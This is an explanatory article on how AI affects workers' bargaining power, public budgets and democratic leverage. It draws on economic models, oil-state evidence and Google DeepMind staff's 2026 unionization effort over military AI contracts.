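Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (*Beliefs about Bots*, 2025) asked German tax advisers about their plans. They told a randomly chosen group of them that, according to a government research institute, computers could already do 100 percent of tax clerks' core tasks and 62 percent of tax advisers'.

Most advisers had underestimated these figures. Those who saw them expected higher revenue and profits than advisers who did not, but planned almost no additional raises and no change in hiring or dismissals. An official schedule largely fixes advisers' fees, so the extra revenue would come from each clerk serving more clients. Clients would save nothing, as with the garage studio's fixed fee.

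The clerks should be in a strong position, because German tax firms have struggled for years to find lower-skilled staff. In the formula, a higher v should raise their pay even if their outside option stays the same. The advisers' plans suggest they expect to keep nearly all of the gain, but if many firms try to take on more clients at once, they will compete for the same clerks and may have to offer raises they hadn't planned.

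### Where call center workers go

Call centers were an early target for AI because most of the work is conversation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no year-over-year declines from 2009 until then. The decline began in rich countries.

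In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left call centers went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent reached technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Other office work in these countries was still growing, but most people leaving call centers didn't get the better office jobs. The jobs they could get elsewhere were already worse than the ones they had left. The figures don't separate people who lost their jobs from people who resigned.

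The outsourcing industry is still growing in the Philippines. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), outsourcing firms there employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion. These figures also cover IT and other office services, so call center work could still be declining worldwide. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI may be making it easier to trade work between countries by lowering language barriers. That would give American employers a cheaper alternative to American staff and Filipino workers more employers to choose from.

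AI could become much cheaper than call center workers. *Where will call center workers go*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 when a person answers it and predicts that AI will do it for pennies. If AI could handle a call as well as a person for 20 cents, an employer would lose money by paying someone who takes ten calls an hour more than $2 an hour for that work. But some companies that dismissed their staff soon hired people again, and many customers prefer to talk to a person.

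### Automating the people who earn rents

A firm saves most by automating workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a driving instructor earns $40 an hour but could earn only $30 elsewhere, and a machine could replace the instructor for $35 an hour. The driving school saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, while the instructor changes jobs and loses $10 an hour. Total output falls by $5 an hour even though the school's profit rises, because the machine uses $35 of resources to free labor worth $30 elsewhere. If the instructor had earned only $30, the school would not have bought the machine.

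Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that this has happened on a large scale. They compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age and ethnicity, across 49 industries between 1980 and 2016. According to the published version, automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in inequality between these groups, and lost rents account for about a fifth of that. They estimate that replacing workers because of their rents canceled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

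*Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026) reports that, within the affected groups, workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay had the largest losses. Many of them had no college degree but had found unusually good jobs. Lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals may now be in a similar position, because many of them earn rents and AI can do part of their work. Licensing laws protect them as long as only a licensed person may do the work or sign off on it. The study's data end before generative AI, so they can't show whether firms are using it to control wages.

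### The layoff trap

Firms may also automate too much because displaced workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms in which each firm decides how much of its workforce to replace. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saved wages but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its competitors.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI does the same job for $30, saving $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income from other jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replaced worker then spends $35 a day less on those products. The setup cost of replacing a worker rises from almost nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest.

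With five firms, each bears only $7 of the $35 in lost sales. Each firm therefore automates 63 percent of the jobs, stopping when the next one would cost $63 a day to set up. If the five firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35 percent.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job, per day | Workers' income per original job, per day (before: $100) |
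|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| 5 | 63% | $2.21 | $55.90 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

Competition makes the problem worse, and with very many firms, automation leaves profits unchanged. In Banerjee and Wang's town, a firm did best by copying the others, so an agreement to keep the teams could have held. In this example, each of the five firms does best by automating 63 percent of its jobs, whatever the other four do, so each would break an agreement to stop at 35 percent. A tax of $28 a day on each automated job would bring the firms back to 35 percent. A universal basic income would help the workers, but the firms would automate just as much.

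The numbers depend heavily on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. If they recover all their income, no sales are lost and the trap disappears. The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Relaxing this assumption or letting wages fall shrinks or delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

Another weakness is that the model measures income and profits in money, so it misses the gains from lower prices. Firms produce as much as before, so when displaced workers buy less, prices fall and everyone else can buy more. These gains would matter a great deal if AI made expensive services cheaper.

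Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. This is consistent with firms foreseeing the consequences of automation and automating anyway, but executives may also prefer to attribute layoffs to AI rather than to earlier hiring mistakes.

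### Power from position and power from organization

Sociologists distinguish structural power, which workers have because of their position at work, from associational power, which they have because they act together. An anesthetist can hold up an operation alone. If one of 50 call center agents resigns, the other 49 can cover the calls, but if all 50 stop work together, nobody answers the phones. In the wage formula, a key position raises v and leaves the employer without a good replacement. Organization mainly raises β, the share of the gain that workers get.

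AI makes the bargaining power that workers get from their position more valuable for a few people and removes it from many others. The physiotherapist who became the bottleneck earned $52.50 an hour even after her outside option fell to $15. If a robot could then do her work for $20 an hour, she would earn $17.50. The people with the strongest positions after AI arrives may therefore lose them when the technology next improves, unless the law requires a person to do the work.

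AI's effect on the power workers gain by organizing depends on which tasks it takes over. Suppose a call center takes in $10,000 a day and pays each of its 50 agents $100 a day. A strike costs the owner $10,000 in revenue and saves $5,000 in wages, a net loss of $5,000 a day. Now suppose AI answers 70 percent of the calls and the owner keeps 15 agents. If each remaining call is worth as much as before, a strike costs the owner $3,000 in revenue and saves $1,500 in wages, a net loss of $1,500 a day.

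The company still loses a net $100 a day for each striking agent, so the 15 agents can push for higher pay about as hard as before. But a full strike now costs the company $1,500 a day instead of $5,000, so the owner can more easily refuse demands about anything larger than the agents' own pay.

If the remaining calls are a weak link, the result is different. Suppose they come from customers in trouble, and the company would lose its whole business if nobody answered them. A strike would then cost the owner $8,500 a day, and 15 people would have more power than 50 had before. They would still have to keep the owner from hiring replacements, which is easier if the work takes long to learn.

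Slower hiring is also a problem for organized workers. A union can strike against dismissals, but when a company leaves vacancies unfilled, no member loses a job, and the membership shrinks as people retire or leave. A union would find it hardest to resist changes like the fall in hiring of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI.

Organized workers who win higher pay also risk being replaced by machines. If a union raised the physiotherapists' β from 0.5 to 0.8, their wage would rise from $40 to $46 in the original example. A machine that costs $43 an hour would then become worth buying. Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings suggest that American firms often respond to high pay in this way. Because a raise can lead to job losses, some unions negotiate over how employers may use AI as well as over wages.

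## Does workers' economic leverage give society its hold over AI?

A physiotherapist who loses her outside option has to accept lower pay. Several writers on AI think a whole society could lose bargaining power in the same way, because governments and owners have to listen to ordinary people only while they need them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Governments and owners have shared power partly because they needed people's work, taxes and military service.
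2. AI reduces that need.
3. Votes, laws and public opinion would not keep their force without it.

If all three are true, society would lose its ability to decide how fast companies develop AI, what people use it for and who is accountable for it. This would happen just as AI became powerful enough for those decisions to matter most.

### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It describes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence just because institutions can't run without them. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate children, and a president who wants to break up a protest by force has to find soldiers who will do it.

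In this account, people can lose influence without any AI system plotting against them. Firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, governments do the same because rival governments do, and those that hold back lose ground. The effects also spread between institutions. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend more on lobbying against rules that would slow them down, much as tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over the economy or the state, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

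Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can vote leaders out or threaten to revolt. A government that lives off oil needs its citizens' taxes less, so it has less reason to build schools and run fair courts. Resource-rich countries tend to end up poorer and worse governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still takes workers to extract.

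Their argument applies to the services Baumol studied. Parents may always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine doubt that governments would have a reason to fund schools if pupils would never earn taxable wages. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil brings in about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

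Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a similar warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he argued that democracy rests on the population being "necessary for the operation of the economy", and that its social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. He is especially worried about wealth, because if AI creates fortunes in the trillions, a few people could control what governments do. For comparison, John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2 percent of American GDP, which would be some $600 billion today, and the richest person already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote.

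Amodei has an interest in making AI sound powerful, since he sells it. But he also supports higher taxes, possibly on AI companies in particular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also conceded that AI is upsetting the balance between capital and labor, according to Futurism.

### Needing people and sharing power with them

Some historical evidence supports the idea that governments grant rights to people they need. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, work and soldiers. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

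Many people do essential work and have little power. In Qatar, foreign workers do nearly all the private-sector work and can't vote, while citizens receive generous benefits. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and those countries need their workers too. Work gives people power only if they can withhold it, which is hard for someone who would be deported or jailed for striking.

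The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of voting differently in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their theory, a rich elite shares power because it fears a revolution. It could promise the poor money instead, but the poor can organize a revolt only now and then, and once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying.

Suppose a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and a successful one would be worth $400 a year to each poor family. If the elite pays each family $1,000 in the year when revolt is possible and nothing in the others, a family gets an average of $100 a year and would do better to revolt. A promise of $400 every year would satisfy the poor, but they have no reason to believe it. If the poor have the vote, they can set taxes themselves and don't need to trust the elite.

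Work matters only indirectly in this theory. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that violence hurts factory owners more than landowners, because unrest disrupts a factory more than a field. Owners whose factories ran without workers would lose less when the army suppressed protests. AI could also make repression easier. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to help governments predict protests and operate weapons without soldiers who might refuse an order. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, automated police and armies would probably threaten democracy more than automated offices would.

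### Evidence from oil states

Researchers can use oil-rich countries to study governments that get money without needing much from their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, which leaves people less inclined to demand a say, and can also afford larger security forces.

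Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They argued that differences between oil-rich countries and others can predate the oil. Kuwait's ruling family, for example, was in power long before anyone found oil there, so comparing Kuwait with Denmark would make oil look like the cause of the family's rule. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and compared resource-rich countries with others in their region. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some tests became more democratic.

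Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from the foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. Including data from the previous century and a half would hide such a change. If they are right, who collects the money matters a great deal. The profits from AI go first to private companies, often foreign ones, and a government receives only what it collects in tax. That makes Amodei's worry about private wealth more pressing than the prospect of governments living off AI as Saudi Arabia lives off oil.

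Even autocracies with oil don't always neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and later had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea cut it only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI by the token, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

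Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting a rebellion when he took power in 1970. Drago and Laine accept this but argue that a ruler who has bought off the population can always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would leave rulers with little to fear.

The economic side of the resource curse is disputed as well. Experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, as Frankel (2026) argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*

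The analogy with oil is also weak because an oil field stays valuable with little effort, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, and the cost of a given AI ability has been falling by a factor of 13 each year. The owners of chips and robots are more likely than AI companies to collect something like oil rents. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect the share of income going to such physical capital to rise toward 100 percent once AI can do all essential work.

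### How long governments and firms will need people

People may remain essential for a long time. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model suggests that people could keep some necessary tasks for decades, and as long as they do, governments will have a reason to educate and tax them. Forecasts of the end of work also have a poor record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, as the former union leader Marty Manley recalls in an essay for the think tank American Compass.

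In response to such objections, Amodei says he thinks slow adoption by companies will only delay AI's effect on jobs. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He argues that earlier machines left gaps for people to fill, but AI companies measure each model's weaknesses and train the next one to remove them. He thinks physical work will protect workers only temporarily, because AI will speed up the development of robots.

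Amodei also doubts that comparative advantage will protect workers. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the cost of arranging a trade can exceed the gains. If AI became so cheap that an hour of human work was worth only 5 cents, and arranging and checking that work cost 10 cents, nobody would hire the person.

Most people could lose their leverage well before AI can do everything. The 15 agents left in the half-automated call center could still push for higher pay, but a strike by all of them cost the owner much less than a strike by the original 50. If a fifth of a country's workers still did essential jobs, they could shut the country down, but they might use that power mainly to raise their own pay.

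Workers also have little direct leverage over the companies that develop AI. A nurses' strike hurts hospitals but would hardly affect an AI company. Most workers can influence AI development only through the government or by refusing to work with AI that their employer has bought. Only the few people who build the models, chips and data centers could halt development directly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a financial crisis or a public revolt could slow AI's spread long before people lost their influence.

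### Would votes and laws be enough?

Some writers expect politics to keep functioning even if AI does much of the economy's work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Retired people are the best everyday evidence for this view. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend large parts of their budgets on pensions and medical care for them, and politicians are reluctant to cut either. Since the early 2010s, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. Retired people vote in large numbers, which has given them a great deal of influence.

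A defender of the argument can reply that retired people live in a country that still runs on other people's work. The workers who pay for today's pensions expect to receive their own later, and many would otherwise have to support their parents. If hardly anyone worked, no group on the voters' side could withhold something the government needed.

The end of the American draft raises the same disagreement. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, two years after it gave 18-year-olds the vote, and did not take the vote back. People can keep a right after the need that helped them win it has gone, but in this case the government still needed young Americans as workers and taxpayers.

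Norway comes closer to a real test because oil provides so much of its government's revenue. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the country is still a democracy. Drago and Laine accept the example but think few countries could copy it. When it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

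It is hard to know how much credit Norway's institutions deserve. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, which the essays compare, differ in too many ways besides their institutions for the comparison to prove anything. Norway also gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, so its government has continued to depend on its citizens.

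Legislators have restricted AI even where unions are weak. Unions now represent fewer than 6 percent of American private-sector workers, down from a peak of about 35 percent in 1954, according to American Compass. Yet in 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In Europe, where union membership has also declined in most countries, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

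These laws are good evidence that governments can regulate AI without pressure from strong unions. They are weaker evidence that governments could do so in a society that no longer needs workers, because non-union workers in America and Europe still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes. A ban on fake intimate images also costs AI companies little. A better test would be whether legislators could slow AI development for years against the wishes of companies that earned much of the national income.

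Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but become less meaningful. Legislators might rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and citizens might find government decisions too complicated to criticize.

Democracy could also weaken while most people still have jobs. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* describes a vicious circle in which inequality gives the rich more influence and feeds corruption and populism. This weakens democracy, which makes it harder to tax the rich. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that the huge investment AI requires has given technology companies a stronger interest in controlling the rules that govern them.

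Voting rights in established democracies seem unlikely to collapse suddenly after mass automation. More plausibly, ordinary voters would gradually lose influence to the owners of AI, especially if the police and army no longer needed many people.

### How automation reaches the public budget

Governments depend on workers most visibly for money. Most European countries tax labor more heavily than capital and use taxes to pay for health care and education, the labor-intensive services that Baumol expected to strain public budgets. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, published in November, examine whether growth from automation would make these services easier to afford. They begin with the primary deficit, which is the government's deficit before interest payments:

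b = e − x·s − k·(1 − s) − c·(1 − e) − z

Here b is the deficit and e is spending on public services, both as shares of national output. The labor share is s, and x, k and c are the tax rates on labor, capital and private consumption. The rest of the budget is z, which they hold constant as a share of output.

Suppose the tax rates are 40 percent on labor, 20 percent on capital and 15 percent on consumption. If the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent, the deficit grows by 5 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 1 percent of output. To cancel this, spending on public services has to fall by about 0.87 percent of output rather than the full 1 percent, because people then spend more privately and the government taxes that spending.

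The economists applied a fuller model to the 27 EU countries using data from 2023. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services, and each automated task at first costs 20 percent less. The result depends on whether governments let public services grow as much as people want.

| | Public services grow with demand | Public services stay the same |
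|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 12% | 14% |
| Growth of public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Change in the deficit (share of output) | almost +1 point | −1.5 points |

If the economy were 12 percent larger, public services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit. That would pay for better schools and hospitals, but not for as much improvement as people would want, unless the government raised taxes or cut other spending.

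The cost disease causes less than 0.1 points of the increase in the deficit. Nearly all of the increase comes from income moving from workers to capital, which is taxed more lightly. The deficit rises even if automation is equally fast in public services and private business. It rises more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because the gap between labor and capital taxes varies between countries.

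Countries that buy their AI from abroad face a bigger problem, like Banerjee and Wang's town. If foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can grow even when public services don't, because profits paid abroad escape the consumption tax and sometimes the capital tax. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the gains.

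Bastani and colleagues study a fairly mild form of automation. Everyone keeps a job, and wages rise in the main scenario, although they fall if capital can't grow. Unemployment would add benefit payments that the model leaves out. The government could more than cover the increase in the deficit by letting pensions and other benefits grow only as fast as prices or wages, but people on benefits would then fall behind the rest of the economy.

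A government can replace the lost revenue by taxing capital more heavily. In the example, taxes on labor and capital together bring in 32 percent of national income. The table shows the tax rate on capital needed to keep revenue at that level as the labor share falls, with the tax on labor still at 40 percent.

| Labor share | Tax rate needed on capital | Part of this revenue that comes from workers |
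|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 24% | 63% |
| 30% | 29% | 38% |
| 10% | 31% | 13% |

The tax on capital has to rise by only about half, which may be manageable if companies can't easily move abroad. But the government ends up getting nearly nine tenths of this money from owners. It also has less reason to protect jobs, because at the final rates it loses about 9 cents whenever a dollar of income moves from workers to owners, down from 20 cents at the original rates. A country can solve its budget problem this way and still end up with a government that hardly needs its workers.

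### What could replace labor's leverage

The ability to work is spread roughly equally because, as Growiec and colleagues put it, everyone has one brain. Other sources of income are much more concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI does all essential work, only policies that spread income from chips, robots and other capital could lastingly reduce inequality. Two such policies are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets, and a universal basic income paid for by taxes on capital.

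Either policy could keep people well off, but income alone doesn't give them leverage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government depends on its citizens when it lives on their taxes, but has power over them when it pays their incomes. Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, shows how easily a government can cut such payments. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend because the state was short of funds. Residents received $1,022 each instead of about $2,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

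Personal shares would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, but people can sell them. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and by the end of the decade a few businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid transition as an example of how sudden economic change can concentrate power. The value of shares also depends on courts enforcing the owners' rights. Even secure property may not preserve influence, since England's landowners lost power to industrialists who became richer than them.

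Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should distribute power as well as wealth, because they could later cut off the wealth. Each citizen would get a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens would gain leverage from being able to withhold this computing power, much as workers can withhold their work.

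The strength of that leverage would depend on how many chips needed a key. Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and ties 2 million to citizens' keys. If a quarter of citizens refused to lease theirs, 500,000 chips would stand idle, or 5 percent of the total, a loss that companies could probably work around. If every chip needed a key, the same protest would idle a quarter of the country's AI chips. One person's refusal would make no difference in either case, so citizens would have to organize, as workers do. Those who lived on the lease payments would find it hard to hold out for long.

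A government could weaken the keys by changing the chips' software or allowing new data centers without them. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the law would have to extend the keys to each new generation. The proposal is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain how to prevent any of this.

| What each person has | What people could withhold | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
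| Ability to work | Their work | Machines replace them |
| Payments from the government | Nothing | The government cuts or stops them |
| A stake in a public fund | Nothing directly | Legislators change the rules |
| Personal shares | Votes at shareholder meetings | They sell them, or the government seizes them |
| A key to computing power | Computing power | The government bypasses the keys |

People would keep their votes under all these proposals, and could vote to defend the proposals themselves. Drago and Laine therefore recommend stronger rules on corruption and campaign finance, and possibly a constitutional duty to meet everyone's basic needs. But they don't expect institutions to be enough, because the people in charge of them would have less and less reason to care about everyone else. They also want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing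 them, so that people remain necessary for longer.

For the time after that, they propose giving each person an AI agent that draws on the person's judgment and local knowledge. The government would tax the agent's earnings as the person's income and so would still depend on millions of taxpayers. This works only if customers prefer such agents to a generic AI system that knows nothing about their owners.

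Companies and countries would have strong reasons to get around many of these measures. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to evade rules that cut their profits, and they expect countries that limit AI on their own to fall behind those that don't. They therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps. International agreement would help, but it takes time.

*Position* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The same reasoning applies to shares, computing keys and constitutional guarantees, which also need a government that still has to listen to its citizens. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor demand the vote while they can still revolt, because they know a promise of money would not outlast the threat of revolt.

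## Where workers have tried to steer AI

A nurses' strike hardly affects an AI company, but some workers are much closer to the technology, either because they build AI systems or because, like screenwriters and journalists, they work for employers that want AI to do part of their job. Both groups have tried to gain a say over AI through their work. Some have asked for pay and job security, some for limits on what AI is used for, and a few for limits on how companies develop it. Their success has depended largely on what they could withhold.

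### Google's staff and the Pentagon

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to use AI in drone operations, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google quietly removed that commitment from its website in February 2025.

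The Next Web reported that by the spring of 2026 Google had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel. Google was also negotiating to let the military use Gemini on classified networks. On April 27 more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse to allow this. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Within days Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on those networks for "any lawful purpose".

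In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google's Pentagon deal from inside its AI lab. Turner lobbied chief scientist Jeff Dean over lunch and wrote to the chief executive. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and nobody evaluated the alternative terms Turner drafted. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, a former employee complains that even senior staff had not won "a single binding provision".

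A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct. It worked by making a controversial project cost more than it was worth. For example, if a contract brought in $50 million and the resignations it provoked cost the company $80 million in lost work, the company would drop it. If the contract opened the way to $500 million of business, the company would keep it despite the same resignations.

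Refusing had also become riskier. Anthropic, the only leading AI company to turn down such a deal, lost its military business when the Pentagon told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar agreements, so the Pentagon could have done without Google. Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their position since 2018.

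### The union at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff wanted Google to recognize a union, meaning that Google would negotiate with it as the representative of a whole group of employees. Of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind, 98 percent backed the bid. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) dates the vote to April 2026 and the union itself to early May.

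The unions have not published how many members they have at DeepMind, so we can infer little from the 98 percent about what the rest of the staff think. If 200 of roughly 1,000 eligible employees were members and all of them voted, 98 percent would be 196 people, less than a fifth of those eligible.

In early May two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, wrote to Google and gave it ten working days to respond. The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the commitment on weapons and surveillance. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

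Google refused to recognize the unions on May 19 but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer started a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognize a union.

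They did so on November 12. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, quotes a union official who accused management of sending human resources staff to the meetings for a "box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. The organizers told colleagues they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

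As of December 1, staff had not yet voted. The rules have favored the unions more since April 2026. According to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a union no longer has to show in advance that most of the staff are likely to support it, and it wins a ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast. Before, the winning side also had to include 40 percent of everyone eligible. If DeepMind had 1,200 eligible staff and 260 voted in favor and 240 against, the unions would win now, but under the old rule they would have needed 480 votes in favor.

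The unions still need enough members for the committee to accept their application. The threshold is 10 percent, or 120 people out of 1,200, and ministers can lower it to as little as 2 percent, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The organizers hope more than half the office will vote, which would make the result harder for Google to dismiss.

Applications for union recognition do not always succeed. In June 2026, just over a year after the Communication Workers Union applied for recognition at an Apple store in Cambridge, the committee decided that the union was not entitled to it (Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026)). The same two unions had applied for recognition at Google UK, and Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records a decision in that case in November 2025. Six months later, Google still had no recognized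 union in Britain.

### Can a union bargain over military projects?

Google would not have to discuss the Pentagon even if the union won the ballot. When the committee imposes recognition, British law requires the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google described the request as covering those three subjects when it refused in May.

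The leading case on how broadly those three words apply is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). The committee had forced the airline Jet2 to recognize a pilots' union, which wanted to negotiate over how Jet2 drew up its rosters. Jet2 replied that rosters were an operational matter. The judges sided with the union on the main point, because a system that decides when pilots work relates to their hours. They also allowed bargaining over a joint committee of managers and pilots to monitor the rosters.

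But the judges also accepted that some proposals are too remote from pay, hours or holidays. The union's lawyer conceded that a rest lounge for pilots on standby did not relate to hours. A right to refuse military projects and an ethics body both seem at least as remote. The unions could probably still bargain over whether an engineer who turns down such a project loses a bonus, since that concerns pay.

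Even where the employer must negotiate, it doesn't have to agree. The judges told Jet2 that it could reject any part of the roster proposal it thought would damage its business. The minister who introduced the narrow list in 1999 called it "minimalist" and expected both sides to find it so restrictive that they would be encouraged to reach a broader agreement voluntarily. Google has little reason to agree to more unless the staff can put pressure on it another way.

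Staff in Britain can strike without a recognized union, but a union is protected from being sued only if it holds a proper ballot and the action concerns a trade dispute. *Part V Industrial action* of the 1992 trade union act defines a trade dispute more broadly than the three bargaining subjects, and includes terms of employment and the allocation of work.

In 1977 the judges in *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* considered a similar moral objection. BBC staff who opposed apartheid had threatened not to transmit English soccer's Cup Final to a satellite that would carry it to South Africa. Lord Denning, the senior judge, thought the threat alone was not a trade dispute, but that it might have become one if the staff had asked for a contract clause excusing them from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

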